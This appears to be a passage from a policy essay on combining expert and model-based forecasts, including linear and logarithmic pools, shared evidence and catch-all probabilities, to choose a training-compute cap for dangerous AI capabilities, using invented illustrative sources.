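A World Health Organization study of diseases from contaminated food shows the same trade-off. Organisers asked 72 experts questions such as what rate of confirmed *Campylobacter* infections a forthcoming EU report would give. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only four of the experts scored above 0.05 for accuracy. Weighting the experts in each panel equally still produced acceptable accuracy. Weighting them by performance kept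 most of that accuracy and roughly doubled the average information score.

The study also found that experts with narrower distributions tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.40. This is a reason for caution about the logarithmic pool, in which narrower distributions have more influence on the result.

### Scoring sources when nobody has seen an onset

Nobody has observed the onset of most of the capabilities that a cap is meant to prevent, so the test questions would have to be about something else. Cooke's panels usually face the same problem, and the method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* therefore requires test questions closely related to the real ones. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the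 ideal question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that becomes known later.

The milestones suggested earlier for stacking would fit this description. Questions about them would be easy to answer with trend extrapolations. Anchor models would need some adapting, but Cotra's formula can already estimate the compute for a narrower skill, as her example of learning video games shows.

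Ten questions would still be a very weak test of calibration at the low end, since on average only 0.5 of the ten true answers should fall below a perfectly calibrated source's 5th percentile. Cooke says that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts.

The resulting weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights leaving out every possible set of three questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one case, and seven of them had weights ranging from 0% to 100%. If all the weight in the illustrative example moved from the trend extrapolation to the expert, the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP would rise from 0.009% to 22.7%. A regulator could limit such swings by mixing performance weights with equal ones, or by using the scores only to exclude sources that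 score very badly.

Estimating the weights statistically does not remove the difficulty. De Carvalho and colleagues show that data can determine the weights of a logarithmic pool, but that some combinations of sources and data leave them unclear.

### What an open weighting protocol would record

Since judgment can't be avoided, a regulator can at least make it possible for others to check. A useful protocol would record:

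- the capability and the date of the algorithms that every source refers to, with any conversions;
- the sources considered, including those left out, and how the regulator grouped them into families;
- whether the sources are rival answers, noisy versions of one answer or separate routes to the danger;
- the exact question that the people setting the weights answered, and the pooling rule that follows from it;
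- each person's weights and reasons, with the range that they would consider defensible;
- the test questions, if any, and every source's answers to them;
- the chance that the proposed cap is too high under each person's weights as well as under the average;
- the events that would lead to a revision, such as a dangerous capability appearing in a small model.

Cotra and Epoch AI each did part of this. Cotra gave reasons and defensible ranges for only one person's weights. Epoch AI published all eight sets of weights, so anyone can work out that two colleagues' views imply 16% and 41%, but it explained the weights only briefly.

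The people who set the weights should also commit to them before anyone calculates a cap. Otherwise, a government could justify a cap it already wanted by choosing weights that are easy to defend after the fact. In the illustrative example, a government with a 1% tolerance could justify a cap at 10^25 FLOP by giving the expert a weight of 2.3% and splitting the rest equally. With a 10% tolerance, any weight for the expert up to about 43% would justify the same cap.

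## How shared evidence gets counted twice

Committing to weights in advance stops a government from choosing them to suit a cap, but it doesn't ensure that the sources draw on different evidence. If three forecasters agree because they all read the same report, their agreement is little more informative than one forecast. Published estimates of dangerous training compute share a good deal of their evidence. A regulator who ignores this may produce a pooled curve that is too narrow, give too much weight to one repeated view, or update several times on a single observation.

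### Where the estimates overlap

The anchor models and the Direct Approach both need a scaling law, although the first start from the brain and the second from errors in predicting text. For the Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu took the law from *Training compute optimal large language models*, a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, and their main calculation assumes that the law's form and exact parameters are correct. The paper also implies that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, whereas Cotra's neural-network anchors used the 0.8th power. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day would therefore need ten times more compute than Cotra's rule implied. Another replied that the paper should still bring forecasts forward overall, because it also showed how to reach a given performance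 with less compute. Cotra's original figures predate the paper, but updating them with it gives the two methods a common input.

The other parts of the two models are also alike. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* is "most similar" to Cotra's, according to its documentation, and both use similar projections to turn a compute requirement into dates.

Judgment-based forecasts overlap with the models because forecasters read the models. Epoch AI's review of ten forecasts warns that judgment-based forecasts may use the models as inputs. The review includes both Cotra's model and a forecast derived from it. According to Epoch AI, how much that forecast should change a reader's view depends on how much the reader already trusted the model and had already taken her new evidence into account. Karnofsky's forecast also draws on several of the models. A commenter on the forum version of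 the review, *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, assumed that the Metaculus forecast did too.

The shared evidence is less obvious in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), which put forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress from the 2022 forecasting tournament into Epoch AI's model. The superforecasters' inputs delayed the model's median date for transformative AI by 29 years, and the experts' inputs delayed it by 16. But the tournament had not asked how much compute transformative AI would require, so both versions kept Epoch AI's distribution for onset compute. Someone who pooled them with the original as three separate estimates of onset compute would count the same distribution three times.

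| Source | Where its compute requirement comes from | Allowance for non-occurrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's model | Brain anchors and a rule for how data grow with model size | Runs up to 10^23 FLOP |
| Direct Approach | The 2022 scaling law and a staff poll | Runs up to 10^25 FLOP |
| Cotra's own forecast | Her model, with revisions | Probably includes her model's |
| Tournament inputs in the Direct Approach | The Direct Approach | The same as the Direct Approach |

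Every forecaster also knows that no existing model has transformed the economy. Some sources account for this fact with an explicit update. Trend extrapolations account for it implicitly, because they start from current models and estimate how much more progress is needed.

Converting old estimates to newer algorithms adds another shared input, the annual rate of algorithmic progress, but an error in this rate can push two estimates in opposite directions. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the illustrative anchor model's median falls from 10^32 to about 10^30.2 FLOP, because six years of faster progress make the old estimate more outdated. The date forecast converted earlier rises from 10^27.9 to 10^28.4 FLOP, because faster progress means more growth in effective compute before the forecast date. So besides identifying the inputs that sources share, one has to work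 out how an error in each input would change each source's estimate.

### Multiplying the curves

The product rule multiplies the sources' densities at full strength:

f(x) = k × f₁(x) × f₂(x) × f₃(x)

where k again brings the total to 100%. The rule differs from the logarithmic pool only in that every exponent is 1 instead of a third. For normal curves, the precisions add up instead of being averaged, which gives 1.92 in the illustrative example. The combined curve has a median of 10^28.0 FLOP and a standard deviation of 0.72 orders of magnitude, so it is narrower than even the trend extrapolation. Its chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP is about 0.001%, compared with 0.75% for the logarithmic pool and 7.9% for the linear pool.

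The combined estimate's 1st percentile is 10^26.4 FLOP. The three sources' 1st percentiles are 10^25.0, 10^26.1 and 10^21.8, so a government with a 1% tolerance would set a higher cap using all three sources than using any one alone. That would be reasonable if the sources were based on separate measurements of the onset, but it is absurd if they are mostly based on one another.

Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, sets out when multiplication is correct. Each person has some private evidence and some evidence that everybody shares. If the private pieces are independent of one another, given the true answer, the group should multiply everyone's probabilities and then divide out the probability that the shared evidence alone supports. With n people the shared evidence enters the product n times, so the group must divide it out n − 1 times. For a yes-or-no question,

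group odds = (product of everyone's odds) / (shared starting odds)^(n − 1).

If two experts each give a 10% chance that a cap is too high, their combined estimate depends on what probability their shared evidence supported on its own. If it supported 50%, each expert's separate evidence lowered the estimate, and the combined figure should be 1.2%. If it supported 10%, their separate evidence changed nothing, and the combined figure stays at 10%. If it supported only 2%, each expert's separate evidence raised the estimate, and the combined figure should be 38%.

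The same applies to whole distributions. If the three illustrative sources all began from one wide curve with a median of 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude, dividing the product of their distributions by that curve twice raises the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP from 0.001% to 0.02%. That is a large relative increase, but the risk remains very low because the calculation still treats all the evidence the sources added after that starting point as independent.

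Estimates of AI risk probably violate that assumption. Dietrich proves that, under certain conditions, it holds only if no subgroup shares evidence that the other members lack. A scaling law that two models use and an expert ignores is such evidence. For these cases, Dietrich gives a step-by-step procedure for building the group's probability from the overlaps in evidence, but whoever uses it must know what those overlaps are.

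### How much a panel is worth

A simpler approach treats the overlap as a correlation between the sources' errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. Suppose n sources are equally good, each with error variance s², and any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average is

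s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An average of m independent sources has variance s² / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

the formula that *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports for the equivalent number of independent experts. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 10 sources | Unlimited sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
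| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler describe their upper bounds as "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explain the intuition behind the result in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*. Cooke found an average correlation of 0.39 within expert panels. That figure measures something slightly different, but if it were used in the same way, it would make his typical panel of 11 worth about 2.2 independent experts.

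*Why Are Experts Correlated?* also describes a related formula by Hogarth, which predicts how closely a panel's average will correlate with the truth. If each expert's answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.5 with every other expert's answers, the average of three experts has a correlation of 0.61 with the truth, and the average of ten has 0.67. No panel of such experts, however large, could exceed 0.71.

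Economic forecasts show the same pattern. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) averages forecasts from growing numbers of participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and finds that each added forecaster improves the average by much less than the one before. It attributes this pattern to the forecasters' average error and to how strongly their errors depend on one another. In 1983, Makridakis and Winkler found similarly diminishing gains from combining forecasting methods instead of individuals' forecasts.

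For pooled curves, the formula gives a result between the logarithmic pool and the product rule. If the three illustrative sources carry as much information as m independent ones, the regulator can multiply their densities with exponents of m/3. A correlation of 1 gives exponents of a third, which is the logarithmic pool, and a correlation of 0 gives the product rule. At a correlation of 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 and the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP is 0.15%. This is only a rough shortcut because the formula assumes that the sources are equally precise, while the illustrative ones differ in precision.

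### When one source is much less precise

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model that allows for dependence directly, and finds the combined distribution quite sensitive to it. Among the illustrative sources, the trend extrapolation has a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the expert has a median of 10^26.5 and a standard deviation of 2. If their errors are independent, the best combined median is 10^27.8. If the correlation is 0.4, it is 10^28.0, and the expert has no influence on it. At 0.5 it is about 10^28.1, so including the expert's lower estimate raises the combined median.

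A negative weight on the expert can be mathematically correct. If the trend and the expert usually err in the same direction and the expert's errors are usually larger, an expert estimate well below the trend suggests that both are too low. But a regulator would be unwise to raise a cap because an expert was worried. Nobody knows the correlation well enough to tell 0.3 from 0.5, and that difference determines whether a lower expert estimate raises or lowers the combined one. A negative weight probably reflects a poor guess about the correlation.

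The overlap is easier to handle when the sources' evidence consists of countable observations. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Zeckhauser, 1971) considers two investigators who sample the same population. One has 30 observations and the other has 40, and they know that they share ten but not which ten. The samples total 70 observations, of which 60 are distinct. The combined evidence is worth even less, about 54.5 independent observations, because nobody can identify and remove the duplicates. The combined average weights each investigator's result by the number of observations only that investigator has, 20 and 30, so a sample that lies wholly inside the other gets no weight.

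Clemen returned to the problem in his 1987 paper *Combining Overlapping Information*, which covers both normally distributed measurements and yes-or-no observations. In the yes-or-no case, the analysts' totals can be enough to work out the result they share. Suppose two analysts each test two AI models for a dangerous capability, with one model in common. If the first finds it in both models and the second in only one, the shared model must have it, so the total is two of the three models. If each analyst finds it in one model, the total could be one or two, and the summaries don't show which. It's therefore worth asking analysts for the underlying cases as well as their conclusions.

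### Copies that crowd out other views

The linear pool doesn't become narrower when more sources agree, so it avoids the false precision of the product rule. It is still vulnerable to duplicates, because every added source reduces the weight of the others. The table shows the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP in the illustrative example when a regulator includes two extra copies of one source and weights all five entries equally.

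| Source with two extra copies | Linear pool | Percentile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.9% | 2.4% | 0.75% |
| Anchor model | 5.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Trend extrapolation | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| Expert judgment | 13.8% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Copies of the trend extrapolation distort the logarithmic pool the most, cutting its risk estimate by a factor of six. Copies of the anchor model lower the linear pool's estimate because they reduce the expert's weight, and raise the logarithmic pool's estimate because they reduce the weight of the narrow trend extrapolation. Under the product rule, two extra copies of the trend extrapolation would reduce the estimated risk to less than one in a hundred billion.

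Estimates that reuse the same evidence are harder to spot when their numbers differ. Five groups may fit slightly different lines to the same benchmark scores and publish medians a few tenths of an order of magnitude apart, which looks like independent confirmation. Extrapolations also take little work to produce, so they are likely to multiply faster than anchor models or careful expert interviews. The regulator can remove this problem by pooling estimates within each family of methods before pooling across families, as long as it has grouped the estimates correctly.

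Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives a test for when one opinion duplicates another. In his example, one person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the lone observer says a chicken is female and everyone else says it is male, an outsider should regard the two answers as equally likely, because after hearing one of the millions, the outsider could have predicted what the rest would say. On this view, an extra opinion counts only to the extent that it could not be predicted from the opinions already heard.

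The test suits estimates of onset compute because it doesn't require tracing who influenced whom. Someone who knew only the Direct Approach's result would not have predicted the far lower chances of transformative AI that the tournament participants gave when an organiser asked them directly. The participants' answers were therefore not copies of that model, although the runs that used their inputs were close to copies.

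### Updating twice on the same observation

Suppose each source has already accounted for the fact that current models are harmless, and the regulator then updates the pooled estimate on that fact again. If the update is a hard cut-off at 10^25 FLOP, repeating it changes nothing, because it multiplies the probability density by 0 below that level and by 1 above it. A graded update keeps some fraction of the density at each level, so applying it twice squares that fraction.

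Epoch AI's update leaves 22% of the density at the size of the largest harmless run and 46% at ten times that size. Applying it twice leaves 5% and 21%.

| Illustrative linear pool, Epoch AI's curve with 10^25 FLOP as the largest harmless run | Chance at or below 10^25 | Chance at or below 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| Applied once | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Applied twice | 0.13% | 1.4% |

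Counting the same evidence a second time moves the 1st percentile from 10^25.1 to 10^25.8 FLOP. A government with a 1% tolerance would then set its cap about five times higher, even though it has no new evidence.

Once the regulator allows for faulty tests, even a hard cut-off lowers the probability of an onset below it without ruling one out. With the one-in-five chance of a missed capability used earlier, updating the linear pool once on the test results leaves a 1.7% chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP. Updating again on the same results cuts this to 0.3%, as though a separate set of tests had also cleared the models.

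It is easy to count the same evidence twice when using published estimates. Cotra and Epoch AI both updated their distributions before publishing them, and Barnett and Besiroglu show the curve before and after the update. A regulator should start from the pre-update curve where one exists and apply a single update to all the sources. If only the updated curve is available, the regulator should update it only on runs completed since publication. An expert's curve is harder to correct, because few people could say how much of their estimate depends on current models being harmless.

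The pooling rule can also count the same update more than once. If all three sources have multiplied their densities by the same likelihood, the product rule counts that likelihood three times, while the logarithmic pool counts it once because its weights add up to one.

### The partial-information model

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) attributes differences between forecasters to the information each has seen. Statisticians had long treated these differences as noise around a correct probability, which suggests taking an average. As an example, a basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone picks one at random, tosses it and gets heads, so the chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is 2/3. If each saw a separate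 toss of that coin land heads, both still say 2/3, but the right combined answer is 4/5.

In their main model, all the relevant information is a large collection of small positive and negative pieces, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of a share d of the pieces, and any two forecasters have a fraction v of their pieces in common. With n forecasters, let

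m = n / (1 + (n − 1)v).

This is Clemen and Winkler's formula with the shared fraction in place of the correlation. The combined probability is

Φ(m × average of X / √(1 − m × d)), where X = √(1 − d) × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is a forecaster's probability, Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula first recovers the sum X that each forecaster must have seen, then estimates what someone who saw all the sums would conclude.

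Suppose two forecasters have each seen a fifth of the information and each give an event a 10% chance. If they have seen the same fifth, the model gives a combined probability of 10%. If half of what each saw is shared, the combined probability is 3.7%, and if none is shared, it is 0.15%. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much separate information the forecasters have. Satopää and colleagues suggest averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together and extremizing more when combining forecasts from people who study separate sources.

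The model is less useful for setting a cap. It starts every event at 50%, and the paper leaves other starting points to future work. Two forecasts of 10% therefore always count as evidence against the event, but under Dietrich's formula they are evidence for it if the shared starting point was 2%. The method of estimating d and v is also risky here, because it treats forecasts far from 50% as signs of good information and similar forecasts as signs of overlap. The illustrative trend extrapolation, with its 0.009% chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP, would look like the best-informed of the three sources, even though it is the one that left out uncertainty in its inputs.

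### Throwing away independent evidence

A regulator who worries about double counting can make the opposite mistake of treating separate confirmations as copies. In Dietrich's example, every member of a group says 70%, but the group should sometimes be more confident than that, like the two forecasters with separate clues described earlier.

Independent evidence can matter even when each piece looks uninformative by itself. Suppose a small training run becomes dangerous only if someone combines a new training method with a new kind of data, and each has an even chance of existing. One analyst learns that the method exists and gives a 50% chance of danger. Another learns that the data exist and also says 50%. Together they know that danger is certain, but every pool of their two probabilities gives 50%, so they have to tell each other what they learned. Satopää and colleagues construct a similar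 example to show that knowing the forecasters' information is independent doesn't settle how to combine it.

When setting a compute cap, the most harmful way to correct for shared evidence would be to discard an expert for having read the models. Dropping the illustrative expert, as calculated earlier, cuts the linear pool's figure at 10^25 FLOP from 7.9% to 0.5%. Nobody could have predicted the expert's 22.7% from the trend extrapolation's 0.009% or the anchor model's 1.0%, so the low end of the expert's curve comes from something other than those two models, even if the expert read them.

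An expert who agrees with a model may still add evidence. Zach Barnett discusses an argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey about a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If the student first checked the answer, or at least the classmate's reliability, the agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Likewise, an expert who tested Cotra's assumptions before accepting them counts for more than one who only repeated her median, but for less than one who reached it by a different method.

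### Listing and pooling the inputs

The easiest remedy is a table with a row for each source and a column for each important input: the scaling law, the rate of algorithmic progress, the benchmark scores, the allowance for harmless models and any other source's results. Such a table would have immediately shown the problem with the tournament runs. But it can list only inputs that people have written down, so it would miss a habit of thinking shared by forecasters in the same profession. Counting the inputs two sources share also doesn't give the correlation between them, because some inputs affect the result far more than others.

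Once the regulator knows which inputs the models share, it can pool opinions about each one before running any model. Everybody with relevant knowledge contributes to one distribution for, say, annual algorithmic progress. A computer then draws a value from it, runs every model with that value, and repeats this many times. For a linear pool with fixed weights, the benefit is that the models no longer assume different rates. If they already used the same distribution, pooling the inputs first would not change the result.

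The method helps more with rules that multiply. Suppose 0.7 orders of magnitude of each illustrative source's standard deviation reflect one common unknown, such as how much later stages of training lower the onset. Taking that part out, multiplying what is left and adding the shared uncertainty back raises the product rule's figure at 10^25 FLOP from 0.001% to 0.008%. More important, the combined standard deviation could never fall below 0.7, however many sources the regulator added. The 0.008% figure still depends on the assumption that the sources share nothing else.

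### Asking experts for a view without the models

Regulators could also seek independent opinions from the start. Jacobs (1995), reviewing statistical methods for combining distributions, argues for training experts in ways that leave their opinions relatively independent. For onset compute, this could mean interviewing people who work on different evidence, such as training methods, cyberattacks and laboratory biology, and collecting their answers before they talk to each other.

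Most experts have already read the best-known models and can't forget them when giving an estimate. Dietrich's formula suggests asking for two curves. All the experts would read the same file of models and public data, agree if possible on what it implies, and state that as the first curve. Each would then give a second curve that also includes everything else they know. Dividing the second curve by the first leaves that expert's private evidence.

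The second step can fail to produce an answer. In the illustrative example, the three precisions add up to 1.92. If the agreed curve had a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, its precision would be 1, and dividing it out twice would leave a precision of −0.08, which no distribution can have. This happens when private knowledge makes experts less certain than the public file did, which is quite plausible for someone inside an AI company who has seen a public trend break down. The second curves would still be useful in that case, but the regulator should average them instead of multiplying them.

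### What climate scientists do about related models

Climate scientists have worked on this problem for longer, because research centres borrow one another's computer code. Knutti and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, give each model a weight proportional to

exp(−D² / a²) / (1 + sum over the other models of exp(−S² / b²)).

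D is the distance between the model's output and observations, and S is the distance between its output and another model's. The constants a and b set how quickly the weights change with these distances. A model whose output is unlike any other's has a denominator near 1. Three identical models each have a denominator of 3, so together they count as one model.

Without its performance part, this weighting would undo the crowding out in the illustrative example. With three identical trend extrapolations, the linear pool's figure at 10^25 FLOP rises from 4.7% back to 7.9%. If each pair had a similarity term of 0.5 instead, each extrapolation would keep half its weight and the figure would be 6.8%.

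S is hard to measure for AI. A climate model produces maps of temperature, rainfall and much else, so two models that make the same odd errors in the same places probably share code. A source on onset compute produces only a single curve, and two sources may have similar curves because both are right. Down-weighting them for agreeing would then discard good evidence. The distance between AI sources should instead depend on their inputs and reasoning, or on their answers to many smaller questions, such as the compute needed for a dozen earlier milestones.

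In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood and colleagues (2020) used a method closer to the product rule. They multiplied the likelihoods from studies of physical processes, the temperature record since industrialisation and ancient climates to estimate how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. They also examined where these lines of evidence might depend on one another and tested how much the result changed under other assumptions. Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C in the tests.

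In a similar test on the illustrative sources, moving the assumed correlation from 0 to 1 raises the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP from 0.001% to 0.75%, a factor of nearly 600. Climate scientists could multiply because their lines of evidence were largely separate and their answer held up when they relaxed that assumption. The linear pool is far less sensitive. If the regulator treats two of the three sources as one family and halves their weights, that chance ranges from 5.9% to 11.6%, depending on which two.

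## How the pooling rule changes the low end and the cap

The choice of pooling rule matters more toward the low end of the compute scale. The table compares three rules in the illustrative example, before any update on harmless models.

| Illustrative example, equal weights | Linear pool | Percentile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1st percentile (log10 FLOP) | 21.0 | 22.9 | 24.2 |
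| 1st percentile | 22.7 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| 5th percentile | 24.4 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| 10th percentile | 25.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Chance at or below 10^24 | 3.6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Chance at or below 10^25 | 7.9% | 2.4% | 0.75% |
| Chance at or below 10^26 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Chance at or below 10^27 | 25% | 17% | 20% |

At 10^27 FLOP, the level of two of the proposed caps, the three pooling rules give nearly the same risk, and a government that tolerates a 10% risk would reject the cap under all of them. At MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the linear pool gives a risk about 60 times as high as the logarithmic pool. The sources are invented, so these figures can't be used to judge the real proposals, but real sources that disagreed as widely would probably produce a similar pattern.

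With a 1% tolerance, the cap would be about 5 × 10^22 FLOP under the linear pool and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP under the logarithmic pool, a ratio of about 260. The ratio falls to 12 with a 10% tolerance and rises to about 1,600 with a 0.1% tolerance.

The gap widens because a narrow normal curve falls much faster below its median than a wide one. The expert's curve has a standard deviation of 2, and the logarithmic pool's has a standard deviation of 1.25. Below 10^26 FLOP, the linear pool's cumulative probability is only slightly more than a third of the expert's. From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, the expert's cumulative probability falls by about half, while the logarithmic pool's falls by a factor of 12. From 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the expert's falls by slightly more than half and the logarithmic pool's by a factor of 22.

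### The linear pool's floor

However confident the other sources are, the linear pool can't fall below the contribution of any single source. It is a sum of weighted probabilities, none of which can be negative, so for any source j

F(c) ≥ wⱼ × Fⱼ(c).

The same inequality limits the cap. If a government tolerates a risk p, its cap can be no higher than the compute level at which source j's cumulative probability reaches p / wⱼ. If the tolerance is 1% and the expert's weight is one third, that level is the expert's 3rd percentile, 10^22.74 FLOP. The illustrative pool's 1st percentile is 10^22.71 FLOP, so the expert's estimate alone in effect determines the cap.

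A source also can't contribute more than its weight, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Someone with a weight of 0.5% who is certain that danger begins at 10^20 FLOP uses up only half of a 1% tolerance.

Percentile averaging and the logarithmic pool have no such floor. Raising the anchor model's median far enough, or narrowing the trend extrapolation enough, can remove the expert's warning from the combined estimate. That is an error if a weight means the probability that a source is right.

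### Changing the weights

Suppose the regulator cuts one source's weight from one third to one tenth and splits the rest equally between the other two.

| Source cut to one tenth (illustrative), chance at or below 10^25 | Linear pool | Percentile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.9% | 2.4% | 0.75% |
| Anchor model | 10.3% | 4.0% | 0.48% |
| Trend extrapolation | 10.6% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
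| Expert judgment | 2.7% | 0.75% | 0.23% |

Removing the expert lowers all three probabilities by a factor of about three. With a 1% tolerance, the cap rises by a factor of about 11 under the linear pool, 7 under percentile averaging and 3 under the logarithmic pool. The linear pool's tail is the shallowest, so the same change in probability corresponds to a larger change in compute.

The logarithmic pool is more sensitive to the trend extrapolation, whose lower weight raises the risk more than fivefold.

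### Allowing for every source being wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake in the background theory, the model or the arithmetic.

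The correction matters most for very small probabilities. Suppose each illustrative source has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the onset is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10^22 to 10^34 FLOP. Three of those twelve orders of magnitude are at or below 10^25, so the chance of error adds 1.25 percentage points to the probability of onset by 10^25 FLOP. The expert's 22.7% barely changes, while the trend extrapolation's 0.009% rises to 1.3%, about 140 times higher.

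Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument yields an extremely low probability, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other estimate will be higher.

A regulator can allow for such mistakes by reserving some probability, called a catch-all component, for the case that every source is wrong. The regulator can add the 5% just described either to the pooled curve or to each source before pooling.

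| Illustrative example, chance at or below 10^25 | No catch-all | Added to the pool | Added to each source first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 7.9% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Percentile averaging | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.75% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

Adding the catch-all to the pool lowers the logarithmic pool's 1% cap by a factor of nine, from 10^25.1 to 10^24.2 FLOP. Adding it to each source has a much larger effect. Allowing even a small chance that the trend extrapolation is wrong keeps its density below 10^25 FLOP from being close to zero, so the expert's view affects the pooled estimate there again. The two pools then differ by a factor of 1.4 at 10^25 FLOP instead of ten. Much of the dispute over pooling rules is therefore about whether to believe one source's thin tail.

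*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) found the same effect in real data. Sixteen climate scientists had given distributions for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most of the distributions were consistent with 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but one lay entirely between 0.06 and 1.0 °C. Multiplying the densities put all the combined probability between 0.7 and 1.0 °C. When Hammitt and Shlyakhter gave every distribution longer tails before combining them, the result was close to the one without the outlier. In the linear pool, the outlier only added a small second peak near 0.5 °C.

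A catch-all of 5% is modest compared with past error rates. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people give ranges they consider 98% certain, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside them. New measurements of physical constants have differed from the old ones by more than 2.3 reported standard deviations in 10% to 40% of cases, instead of the expected 2%.

Where the catch-all goes matters as much as its size. Cotra put 10% above the evolution hypothesis, in an arbitrary "dummy distribution" whose exact position made no difference to her dates. For a cap, this is worse than having no catch-all, because it shrinks every probability at the low end by a tenth. In the illustrative example, putting the 5% above all the sources would lower the logarithmic pool's figure from 0.75% to 0.72%. Cotra's catch-all allowed for her forecast being too early, but it has since turned out to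 be too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although she was right about much else.

The lower part of a catch-all must still fit the evidence, so it would be removed if tests cleared every model up to 10^25 FLOP. Adding the catch-all would then raise the logarithmic pool's chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP only from 4.4% to 4.7%, so the catch-all matters most for capabilities that nobody has tested well.

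### From a curve to a cap

A fixed risk tolerance turns any of these curves into a cap, but it gives no reason to choose 1% over 5%. Minimising expected loss gives a reason if someone can put values on the harm from setting the cap too high and the harm from setting it too low.

Suppose each extra order of magnitude of permitted compute brings benefits worth b, and a cap at or above the onset causes harm H. With the cap c on the log scale,

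expected loss = H × F(c) − b × c + constant.

The best cap is where raising it slightly adds as much expected harm as benefit, on the lower slope of the curve:

f(c) = b / H.

The rule uses the density at the cap where a fixed tolerance uses the cumulative probability. In the illustrative example, the results are similar.

| Illustrative cap (log10 FLOP) | Linear pool | Percentile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
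| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% tolerance | 22.7 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| Least expected loss, b/H = 1% | 22.6 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| 5% tolerance | 24.4 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Least expected loss, b/H = 5% | 24.9 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

A fixed tolerance minimizes expected loss if harm is proportional to how far the cap exceeds the onset, measured in orders of magnitude, perhaps because a higher cap lets more developers build the dangerous system. Let h be the harm from each order of magnitude of excess, b the benefit of each order of magnitude of legal compute, and F(c) the probability that the onset is below the cap c. Raising the cap slightly then adds expected harm of h × F(c) per order of magnitude, and the best cap satisfies F(c) = b / h. A government with a 1% tolerance is acting as if an order of magnitude of excess did 100 times as much harm as an order of magnitude of legal compute does good.

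For a single proposal, *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses the standard cost-loss rule, which is to take a precaution when the probability of harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. Suppose that lowering a cap from 10^25 FLOP to a level known to be safe would cost 3% of the harm it might prevent. A government that believes the illustrative linear pool (7.9%) should lower the cap, but one that believes the logarithmic pool (0.75%) should not. If the ratio were 0.5%, both should lower it, and if it were 10%, neither should.

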